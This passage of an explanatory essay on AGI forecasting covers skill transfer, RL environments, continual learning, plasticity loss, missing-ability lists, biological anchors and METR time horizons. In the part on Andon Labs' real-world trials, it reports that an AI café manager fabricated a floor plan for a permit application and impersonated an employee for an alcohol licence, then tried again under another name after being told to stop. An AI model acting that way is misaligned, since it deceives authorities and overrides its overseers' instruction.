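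A single rate of transfer therefore shouldn't be applied to the whole economy. A gain in mathematics brought at least as large a gain in programming, while a gain in one simulated world brought less than a tenth as much in the next. A lawyer's written analysis is probably closer to the first case, because pretraining includes a lot of legal text. Operating a particular hospital's booking system is closer to the second.

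### Clean tasks and messy ones

All these experiments end in a score within minutes or hours, so they provide little evidence about work with vague goals and consequences that take months to appear, which forecasters often call "messy". Evidence about messy work has to come from finished products and much rougher tests.

On the cleanest tasks, models now do original research. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about it. According to Wiblin, this was a general language model working without mathematical software. It listed ways to refute the conjecture and tried them until one worked, using a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. The result is good evidence of what such a model can do, but OpenAI did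 not say how much compute it had used or how many other problems it had tried, so it is hard to estimate how often the model would succeed.

Wiblin also collected results from tests that resemble ordinary work. They date from early July 2026.

| Test | Task | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-specified tasks from 44 professions | Graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time | The graders were AI models |
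| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000, against an estimated $60,000 or more for a good human player | The best strategy is unlike real business |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of work in fields such as product management | The leading model, Claude Fable, fully completed about 3% of tasks | Partial success counts for nothing |
| Andon Labs' shop, San Francisco | Run a real shop | Bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months | One shop, with no human manager for comparison |
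| Andon Labs' café, Stockholm | Run a real café with two human baristas | Bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months | One café, with no human manager for comparison |

GDPval is the most informative contrast with the others. In September 2025 the best models beat experienced professionals on about 40% of its tasks. The change of graders makes the later figure less certain, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. Models can evidently do many separate pieces of professional work, including work that no program can score. They are weaker at deciding which pieces are worth doing. In the vending simulation they seldom tried to work out where the profit came from. The AI manager in San Francisco handled daily operations tolerably but did almost no long-term planning, and the one in Stockholm bought 120 eggs although its café had no way to cook them.

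The 3% score on AA-Briefcase is compatible with being close to success, because a model must meet every requirement of a task to pass. Suppose a task has 30 independent requirements and a model meets each one 89% of the time. It will meet all 30 only 3% of the time. Raising the rate to 97% would lift the score to 40%. The number of requirements here is invented, and real failures tend to come together. Still, scores on such a test can rise suddenly, so a forecaster should also ask for the share of requirements met. Strict scoring makes sense for a test of whole jobs, because a client may find a strategy report with three serious mistakes useless.

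The shop and the café are the most realistic tests and the hardest to interpret. Most of the money the shop lost went on San Francisco rent, and Wiblin notes that most new cafés run by people close within a few years. A bank balance also leaves out the value of stock and equipment. To measure the AI manager's skill, Andon Labs would need similar shops with human managers and the same starting money. The trials do show which problems come up outside a simulator. The Stockholm manager arranged electricity and broadband, but made up a floor plan for its outdoor seating application. It also impersonated an employee to apply for an alcohol licence, and when told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

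None of these results measures transfer directly. A model might fail at running a shop because skills from coding don't carry over, or because nobody has trained it on anything like a shop. If it succeeded, the reason might only be that its developer had trained it on many simulated shops. To separate these explanations, a company would have to train one copy of a model only on checkable tasks and another on business tasks as well, then give both the same job.

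Forecasters also want to know whether the gap between clean and messy work is closing. Wiblin describes the progress on messy work as a move from "catastrophic failure to mere failure", but he thinks no existing evaluation can show whether the gap is closing, because points on one kind of test don't correspond to points on the other. Forecasters can avoid this problem by measuring the gap in years. For a given occupation, they can record when models first match people on well-specified tasks and when models first match them at the whole job. On GDPval's figures, models passed the first milestone for many professions between September 2025 and July 2026. Andon Labs' shops had not passed the second by July 2026. A lag of two years would require only a modest correction to a forecast, but a lag of ten years would be the largest factor in it.

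These results date from mid-2026 and may already understate what models can do, because stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, have come out since. On Vending-Bench 2, for example, typical earnings rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year. At that pace, models would reach the $60,000 estimated for a human about nine months later. This trend is a weak basis for a forecast, though, because developers trained some newer models not to use ruthless tactics, which lowers their earnings.

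### An environment for every kind of work

If skills don't carry over by themselves, companies can train them one at a time. An industry now builds RL environments in which models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. There are over 100,000 tasks for Xiaomi's programming agents and nearly a million environments for Reflection AI's Beam. Reliable prices are scarce, but Beren Millidge, whom Dwarkesh Patel quotes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, speaks of billions of dollars paid to doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and example answers.

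A rough calculation shows when this training would become too expensive. Suppose the economy has 1,000 kinds of desk job, each made up of 100 tasks, and a good environment for one task costs $10,000. The total would be $1 billion, a small fraction of the roughly $600 billion that Wiblin expects the industry to invest in 2026. But if each of 1,000 large employers needed its own versions because its software and procedures differ, the total would be $1 trillion. These inputs are guesses, but the conclusion holds when they change. General professional skills are affordable to train in this way, but skills specific to one workplace would be too expensive unless environments became much cheaper.

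It may well fall, because models can now build environments themselves. *Skill2Env* (2026) describes a system that generates environments around general abilities rather than particular jobs. After training on 1,500 worked examples from these environments, an open model's average score on seven agent benchmarks rose from 36.6 to 45.0. The model learned by imitating the examples, not by RL, so some of the gain may reflect the skill of whatever produced them. DeepSeek did use RL on its artificial tasks, so its results are better evidence that practice in generated environments can carry over to other tests. *SearchEyes* (2026) cites several similar projects, including Gym-Anything, which aims to turn any software into an environment.

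Choosing environments well could also reduce the number needed. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that agents transfer better to unseen settings after training in information-rich environments that require complex planning. A few hundred such environments might improve transfer more than thousands of simple ones.

However much is spent on generated worlds, somebody still has to decide what counts as success, and the simulation has to respond as the real world would. In Vending-Bench 2, the best strategy is apparently to talk suppliers into giving stock away almost free and then sell only high-margin items such as family-size bags of crisps. RL would find that strategy, but a real shop that relied on it would fail. Software can serve as its own simulator, which helps to explain why office tools came first. There is no such ready-made simulator for customers, employees and competitors,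 and waiting for their real reactions takes months.

### Patel's argument from the training effort

Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks the effort put into environments is evidence that AGI is a long way off. People don't rehearse every program they might one day have to use. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, he argues, it is pointless to build skills into them beforehand, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

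Patel's best example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a standard image classification problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel replies that her laboratory prepares slides in its own way and that next week she will have a different small problem. Building a training pipeline for each would take more work than it saved. He argues that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build such a pipeline for every task they do. He expects AGI within the next decade or two.

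One reply is that companies need the laborious kind of RL only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then discover a better way to learn. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that a company that believed in this plan would not bother to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides. The second point is weak because customers pay for slides and spreadsheets now, and that income helps fund research, so a company might teach these skills whatever it expected to happen in 2029. A reader commenting below the essay answers the first point. Agents that write code and analyse experiments could speed up ordinary research without a child's way of learning, and if they sped it up enough, 5 to 15 years of work might take 1 to 3.

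Others reply that training a skill once and sharing it among all copies of a model is more efficient. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job depends on knowledge specific to one company. The cost calculation above supports the latter point.

The same reader challenges the dilemma itself. Practice in enough varied environments might teach a model to cope with new ones, much as pretraining on varied text taught common sense. Such an agent would take notes and work things out during the task, without any change to its weights. AdA's results in XLand show that RL can produce this kind of learner, at least within one family of simulated tasks. If this works more widely, training in today's environments is a way to produce models that learn on the job, rather than a substitute for that ability. The small gains that Xi and colleagues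 measured between environments are evidence against this, but their models had trained in a single environment.

The reader also suggests that thousands of copies of an AI could notice which skill they lacked, build environments for practising it, and train in them together. They might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person and still learn the job sooner. This would not work for tasks that copies can't practise in parallel, and the reader gives winning a war as an example.

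Events in 2026 have supported Patel's critics on how useful AI would be, but not on continual learning. Patel expected AI companies to reach revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. By July 2026, Wiblin thought OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for combined annualised revenue of more than $200 billion by December. He attributed the improvement in agents to more scaling and RL, and saw no progress on continual learning. Pre-built skills have evidently been worth more, and sooner, than Patel expected. Still, $200 billion is at most about 2% of the tens of trillions of dollars that he says knowledge workers earn each year.

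Better evidence than revenue would be the number of environments a company needs to teach its model each new kind of work. If that number falls steadily with each new field, training is producing general learners, and the list of remaining jobs will shrink quickly. If every new field takes as many environments as the last, Patel is right about the current method, and the date of AGI depends on when someone finds a better one.

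## Listing the missing abilities and how long each may take

Many forecasters who think AGI needs better methods than we have today start by listing the abilities that current systems lack. They estimate when researchers will supply each one, then combine the estimates to forecast AGI, which they expect once the last ability is in place.

Four abilities appear on most lists of what is missing. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience during use. Planning at several levels of abstraction means dividing a distant goal into parts, and those parts into actions. A learned model of the world lets an agent predict what its actions will do. Generalisation far from the training data means coping with situations unlike any seen before. Forecasters who make a list have to state what stands in the way, while those who extend a trend line do not. But a list can include abilities that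 AGI doesn't need or omit some that it does, and combining the estimates of how long each ability may take is harder than it seems.

### Whether reward is enough

Some of RL's founders think it needs no extra ingredients in principle. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its abilities can all serve to maximise reward. Its co-authors include Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. To be good at avoiding hunger, for example, a squirrel has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals. Even a trivial reward might call for intelligence. An agent given one point for each round pebble would have to understand tides to collect as many as possible, and might persuade people to help or set up a company to gather them.

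TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis so vague as to be almost meaningless, and objects that Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of giving specific evidence. The criticism is partly fair. It is close to true by definition that the best possible pebble collector would have many abilities. Whether an agent learning by trial and error would acquire them is an empirical question. Silver and colleagues conjecture that it would, but don't guarantee sample efficiency. In the deep-sea grid, for example, the reward at the end is enough to define the best policy, but an agent pressing buttons at random has almost no chance of finding that policy on a large grid. The hypothesis could therefore be true whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2128.

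Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, are more concrete. They want agents that learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, act through the same kinds of interface that people use, and plan by predicting the consequences of their actions. They also want rewards to come from measured results rather than from an expert's opinion of a proposed action, because an agent cannot discover a strategy that its judge underrates. Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

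Developers have already made some progress in this direction, as agents now operate computers and learn from running code. Open-ended work is harder. Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding a health assistant for improvements in sleep and resting heart rate, but such an assistant might learn to recommend sedatives. They would adjust the reward based on the user's satisfaction, which brings back human judgement, but only after the user has felt the results.

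They also believe today's technology is a sufficient foundation, given the right algorithms. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

### Learning on the job

On the website of his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel named the lack of continual learning as his main reason for doubting that AGI was imminent. He compared teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has never touched the instrument. A model may pick up his taste during a session, but it loses most of that when the session ends. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

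Two replies to the essay dispute its date or its diagnosis. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted the same milestone for the end of 2028. He expected automated programmers to speed up research, and companies meanwhile to retrain their models every week, and later every day, on what had happened at work. Ryan Greenblatt argued that the gap is one of degree, because people learn on the job mainly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which resembles an RL update. He thought AI systems were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but that both weaknesses were shrinking.

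If Greenblatt is right, continual learning may not belong on the list. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon reach 10^27, over 3,000 times as many. A system that learned as much as a person from each unit of computation would therefore far exceed human level almost immediately. He expects companies to automate AI research before they build such a system, by using far more data and practice than a person needs.

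### Networks that stop learning

Researchers can test directly whether a network is able to keep learning. It may lose old skills as it acquires new ones (catastrophic forgetting), or become worse at learning anything new (loss of plasticity). Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, again including Sutton, studied the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024).

Their main test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired up categories from a set of 1,000 and gave a network one pair at a time, such as cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. For each pair, the network trained on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and then had to classify 200 new ones. It kept its weights from one pair to the next, except in the final layer. Since later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, a fall in accuracy would mean the network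 was losing its ability to learn.

Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, they were at best slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Dohare and colleagues found the same pattern with many designs and settings, which mainly affected when the decline began.

The RL version failed more severely. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk using PPO, a standard algorithm that developers have also used for RLHF. Dohare and colleagues changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps. The ant learned well until the first change, then did worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed the same, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. An RL agent's experience changes as its behaviour changes, so it has to keep adapting even when its environment stays the same.

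Inside the failing networks, many units had become inactive and the weights had grown. Continual backpropagation counters this by finding the units that contribute least and giving them new random incoming weights. It sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the change does not disturb what the network already does, and protects new units from replacement until they have had time to become useful. In one layer of 512 units, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates. With this method, networks kept their plasticity throughout the image tests. A penalty on large weights, a much older technique, also worked well on ImageNet.

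The experiment found an obstacle and a way around it, but in small networks. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same problem in language models with 5 to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy. Larger models at first became better at learning Vietnamese because practice with other languages helped, but eventually every model got worse at it. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, while one with 83 million parameters declined only after the seventh.

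They fitted a formula to the point at which the decline began:

T = 1.3 × 10^−5 · P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks, and P is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. A model ten times larger can train on about 6.7 times as many tokens before it declines. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion parameters and about 9 trillion for 7 billion.

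Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale delays loss of plasticity but cannot prevent it. The length of the delay matters more for forecasting. By their formula, a model with a trillion parameters would decline at about 540 trillion tokens, roughly 16 times as much text as Microsoft AI used to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1. This estimate is very rough, because such a model is 3,000 times larger than any they tested. If it is approximately right, though, loss of plasticity is not what prevents the largest models from learning on the job. The ant's collapse is a reason for caution, since a formula for text prediction may not hold for long RL runs.

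The cause in language models also remains unclear. In one model, over 95% of the units in a single layer became nearly inactive, but the model with the most severe decline showed no increase in nearly inactive units after the fifth cycle. Reviving idle units may therefore not be enough. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, however, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments are weak evidence for this. In the one image test that required the network to remember old categories, Dohare and colleagues kept training it on those categories because they were not studying forgetting.

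### Planning and predicting

Sutton considers long-range planning and abstraction one of the largest remaining challenges. In IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, he explains why with the example of someone crossing a street, who thinks about reaching the other side rather than about each muscle. Abstraction can greatly reduce the number of plans an agent has to consider. An agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible plans. If it can first pick three intermediate goals that divide the route into four stretches of five steps, it has only 4 × 10^5 to consider. This reduction depends on picking good intermediate goals, and how an agent should learn to do that is still an open research problem.

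Sutton proposes letting an agent learn "options", courses of action that last many steps and that it can treat as a single choice. In July 2026 he co-founded Oak Lab to build such an agent. According to 钟 (2026), in *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*, the agent's design combines options with a learned model of the world. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that the company wants the agent to learn in real time on about 20 watts. The company has not yet shown that the design scales.

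Delayed reward may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel asks how an agent could learn to build a company when the payoff comes after ten years. Sutton answers that temporal-difference learning already deals with this. Suppose a founder sees a 2% chance of selling the company for a billion dollars, and signing a large customer raises it to 3%. The expected return immediately rises by $10 million, which reinforces whatever led to the signing. Accurate estimates are hard to learn, because a founder sees far fewer companies succeed or fail than the number of games a backgammon program can finish. Pretraining may help, since the training text describes thousands of companies. GRPO doesn't use such estimates. Developers could add them without any new principle, but training an accurate estimator for very long tasks would be difficult.

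Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers world models the main missing ability. He argues that text contains too little about the physical world, and that machines should learn from video by predicting an abstract representation of what will happen, rather than every pixel. Sutton makes the related complaint to Patel that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen. Patel objects that a model will readily predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton responds that the model will not be surprised when the prediction is wrong, and will not change as a result.

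That exchange combines two questions. The first is whether a model can predict the effects of actions. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence that it can, at least in small deterministic games, because it could hardly have beaten the human move counts without predicting what each move would do. The games do not test LeCun's claim about the physical world. The second question is whether a failed prediction permanently changes the model, which is a question about continual learning. Listing prediction and continual learning as separate blockers therefore counts part of the same problem twice.

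### Whether language models are the wrong base

Sutton objects more broadly that language models start with imitation instead of a goal. He tells Patel that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so what a model learns by imitation cannot serve as a first approximation to knowledge. Patel answers that imitation lets a model get some answers right, after which RL can supply the goal. Sutton accepts that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but says that mathematics only requires working out the consequences of known rules, whereas facts about the world have to come from experience.

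Sutton also appeals to history, arguing in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods built on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to general methods that make better use of computation. AlphaZero surpassed AlphaGo without using human games, but it could practise easily in an exact simulator. Silver and Sutton write that agents of that period never progressed from simulators to open-ended problems, and that human data gave later systems the breadth those agents lacked. The history is good evidence that experience will eventually provide most of the training, but much weaker evidence that a pretrained model is a bad place to start.

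Sutton's other remarks are more favorable to language models. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he counts Claude Code, a programming agent built on a language model, alongside AlphaGo and AlphaProof among systems capable of "true creativity and true discovery", because running the code shows whether an idea worked. He described language models to Sequoia Capital as roughly a quarter of intelligence. Despite his objection, he told IBM that there was a one in four chance of human-level AI within five years.

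Sutton argues that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, finds a solution to the problems in the training data but has no tendency to find one that generalises to other problems. He says that when a model does generalise well, researchers have adjusted it until it did. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also said in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours but is still a less capable programmer than a gifted student who practised for 100.

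The small gains that Xi and colleagues measured between agent environments fit this view, but the large gains in programming after maths training fit it less well. Sutton's response to such successes is that nobody outside the companies knows what the models had already been trained on, which is a good reason to prefer tests with unfamiliar content. For a forecast, though, it matters little whether good generalisation comes from the algorithm or from researchers' adjustments, as long as the adjustments keep working.

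### Multiplying the probabilities

A forecaster who has a probability for each item can multiply the probabilities together. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), written for a forecasting contest, multiplies the estimated chances of each step happening by 2043, given that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
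| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Only the first two steps concern missing abilities, and their combined probability is 24%. The estimate falls from there to 0.4% because the target is AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take to include large-scale deployment. The 0.4% is therefore not a forecast of AGI defined as a system able to do desk work at any price.

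Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. Ten steps at about 58% each would give their result. At 80% each, the product would be 11%, and a 50% product would require about 93% per step. They defend the method by arguing that their steps leave room for different routes to AGI and that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. For example, they assume that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than ours does.

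The defence is reasonable, but the adjustments may still be too small. The 60% for robots applies to a world that already has AGI able to learn faster than people for less than $25 an hour. Companies there could put vast numbers of artificial engineers to work on robots, so 60% seems too low.

The forecast depends heavily on whether the missing abilities would arrive independently. Suppose AGI needs five abilities, and each has a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. If they are independent, the chance of having all five by then is 0.6^5, or about 8%. If one discovery would supply all five and nothing else would supply any of them, the chance is 60%.

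Now suppose there is a 60% chance that AI research goes well. Each ability has a 90% chance if it does and a 15% chance if it doesn't. Each ability still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of all five is now 35%, because each success is evidence that research is going well. The first ability has a 60% chance. If it arrives, the second has an 83% chance, and the fourth and fifth each have about a 90% chance once all the abilities before them have arrived. Forecasters who use 60% for all five leave out this evidence.

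Whether the abilities arrive independently also affects the forecast date. If each missing ability has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the median wait for one is about 7 years. For five independent abilities, the median wait for the last is about 19 years. Assuming independence rather than a shared cause can therefore move a forecast by 12 years, even if the estimate for each ability stays the same.

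There are good reasons to think the missing abilities share a cause. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AGI might work, thinks that human abilities come largely from one learning algorithm that researchers have yet to discover, and that language models will not reach AGI. If he is right, AI could gain several of the missing abilities at once, and there might be little warning. Automated AI research would also help with all of them. Demis Hassabis has suggested that AGI may need only one or two more breakthroughs, although he names several weaknesses, including continual learning and long-term planning. But progress has been very uneven across abilities, which is a reason to treat them separately. Models can solve olympiad problems that few people can, but they still do not learn on the job, an ability that every mammal has, as Patel points out to Sutton.

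### Coding agents in late 2025

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He said agents could not learn continually or use computers well enough, among other failings. He also called RL a poor way to learn, because it rewards every step of a successful attempt, including the mistakes, whereas a person would review the attempt to work out which steps had helped. Within two months he had revised his view of agents and was using them for most of his programming.

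The agents had not visibly gained any of the missing abilities in the meantime. They still kept nothing in their weights from one session to the next, and developers still trained them with RL. Greenblatt had made the better diagnosis in his reply to Patel that June. Agents could not then match a human programmer given three hours, and he attributed this to confusion and poor work as agents, which more training can reduce, rather than to an inability to learn on the job.

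Programming is an easy case for working around a lack of memory, though, because the code records most of what earlier sessions did, tests show what works, and an agent can undo its mistakes. Patel had already acknowledged that written summaries would work better in software than elsewhere. Someone can also change their view of coding agents without changing their forecast for AGI.

A forecaster can estimate how much to change her view. Suppose she gave a 50% chance that continual learning was a real blocker for AGI. She might put the chance of such an improvement in coding agents at 40% if it was a blocker and 80% if it wasn't. Her new probability that it is a blocker is 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 33%. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows that the improvement should make her less confident in this blocker without ruling it out.

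### Telling a real blocker from a supposed one

A missing ability is a real blocker if it prevents some kind of work and has no practical workaround. Anyone who claims to have found one should therefore be able to name a task that no system will do until it has that ability. Patel gives the good example of an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. A system might pass this test by keeping excellent notes, in which case he would have to accept that notes were enough.

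Forecasters can also compare human workers to estimate how much an ability matters in a given job. If a skilled temporary worker with good handover notes does nearly as well as someone who has held the post for six months, an AI's inability to learn on the job will matter little. If the temporary worker does far worse, the lack of continual learning could plausibly keep AI from doing that job, at least until the notes improve.

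If a weakness shrinks steadily with more training or larger models, it may only delay AGI, and the rate at which it shrinks gives some idea of how long. A weakness that stays the same through several tenfold increases in training or model size is more likely to need a new method.

| Ability | What to expect if it is a real blocker | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | An agent is no better after six months in a job than after a week, even with good notes | Wiblin saw no progress by July 2026, but agents became much more useful without it |
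| Planning at several levels | An agent that can do every step of a long project still fails at the whole | The AI shop manager in San Francisco handled daily operations tolerably but did almost no long-term planning |
| World models | An agent cannot work out the effects of its actions in an unfamiliar setting | The best models do so in ARC-AGI-3's small games, which leave out the physical world |
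| Generalisation | Every new field needs as much training as the last | Skills carry over well from maths to code, but poorly between some agent environments |

The calculation can include doubts about whether an item belongs on the list. Suppose each of the five abilities in the earlier example has a 30% chance of proving unnecessary. The chance that a given ability is either unnecessary or achieved by 2040 is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%. For all five together, if they are independent, the chance is 19% instead of 8%. Lists can also be too short, because researchers tend to discover some obstacles only after they have removed others. One forgotten ability of the same kind would lower the 19% to 14%.

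## Turning measured trends into dates

Anyone who lists missing abilities still has to guess when each will arrive. Two other methods start from measurable quantities. One is to estimate how much training compute human-level ability needs and when a developer could afford it. This method shaped many forecasts in the early 2020s and gave dates around the middle of the century. The other is to extend a measured trend in what models can do until it reaches the level AGI would need, which gives dates from 2027 to the 2030s, depending on the trend.

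### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report forecasting when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train such AI with 2020 algorithms. She then estimated how fast better algorithms would reduce that amount and how much compute the best-funded project could buy each year. Her forecast was the first year in which the project could buy enough.

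Cotra assumed the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and guessed that an equally capable neural network would need roughly ten times as many. She was far less sure how much training it would need, so she divided her probability among six "anchors".

| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs while a person grows up | 5% |
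| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |

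She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were too low. Her median date was about 2052.

The three horizon anchors, which hold most of the weight, differ only in the effective horizon length. This is the amount of experience, measured in time, that a learner needs on average before it can tell whether a small change in its behaviour was an improvement. A model that predicts text finds out after every token. An RL agent that runs a company for a year and sees only the final profit finds out after a year. The training compute C is then

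C = F · H · N

F is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience, H is the effective horizon length in seconds, and N is the number of learning signals it needs. Suppose F is 10^16 and N is 10^14, a round number chosen for illustration. With H at one second, training takes 10^30 operations. With H at one year, or about 31.5 million seconds, it takes about 3 × 10^37.

If training compute grows fourfold a year, a 30-million-fold increase takes more than 12 years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient a year, it takes about seven. This calculation was the best quantitative argument that RL was far from AGI, but it depended on a quantity nobody had measured for general ability.

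The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task, because an agent that uses temporal-difference learning and estimates future reward well gets a signal long before the task ends.

### What pretraining did to the argument

The long-horizon anchor assumes that each of the N learning signals arrives after a long wait. Developers have found that a model can get nearly all of them from text, one per token, and then learn long tasks from a relatively small number of RL episodes. Suppose a brain-sized network got its 10^14 signals at one second each, then needed 100 million year-long RL episodes, the same number of episodes as Reflection AI's Beam. The episodes would add 3 × 10^15 seconds to the first 10^14, and the total compute would be about 30 times the short-horizon figure instead of 30 million times.

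In 2022, Cotra herself brought her median forecast forward to about 2040, partly because she had come to think it more likely that training on short horizons would be enough.

Pretraining weakens the argument but does not refute it. Nobody can collect 100 million year-long episodes of real management, whatever compute costs, so the agent must learn from simulations, from far fewer episodes, or from shorter tasks whose skills carry over. Nobody knows how many long episodes a pretrained model needs to become a good manager. The question about H has become a question about how well skills transfer, which experiments can at least address.

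### How the report has fared

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that the brain's computation is a poor guide to what a machine of a different design would need. The lifetime anchor gives his objection some support. The largest training runs now use thousands of times as much computation as a human brain does during childhood, and the resulting systems are superhuman at some tasks but poor at others that every child can do.

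Later critics have focused on the speed of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied on the only study then available, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a given standard halved every 16 months. She assumed that the compute needed for transformative AI would halve more slowly, every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the compute needed 16-fold, while halving every eight months reduces it about 33,000-fold. Halving every 16 months reduces it 180-fold, so Cotra's date would have been too late even if she had used that rate unadjusted.

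Some critics wonder whether Cotra unconsciously chose inputs that would give a respectable answer, since several of her assumptions moved in the same direction when she revised them. She had little choice on algorithmic progress, because she had only one study to go on. The suspicion is nearly impossible to test, but it is a good reason to publish a forecast's inputs and show how much each one changes the date. Cotra did both, which is why others could find the error.

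### METR's time horizons

Cotra now works at METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models and publishes the most widely used trend in AI forecasting. The trend tracks time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks a finished model can do. Despite the similar name, a time horizon is unrelated to the effective horizon length, which is how long a learner waits for feedback during training.

METR's researchers assembled a suite of tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest take many hours. They paid skilled people to do the tasks and used the times of those who succeeded, though for many of the longest tasks they had to rely on estimates. They then gave each task to a model several times and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

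p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p(t) is 50% whatever the value of b.

A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, roughly the measurements for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, has a b of 1. The curve then predicts success on 94% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The hours measure how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the model takes to do it or how long it can work unattended.

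The best models' horizons rise in a nearly straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date. Wiblin summarises the pace as a doubling every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months since. After enlarging the suite in January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while the same calculation with the earlier suite gave 109 days. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The models had not changed, so the choice of tasks alone can alter the estimated doubling time by about a fifth.

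### From twelve hours to a work-year

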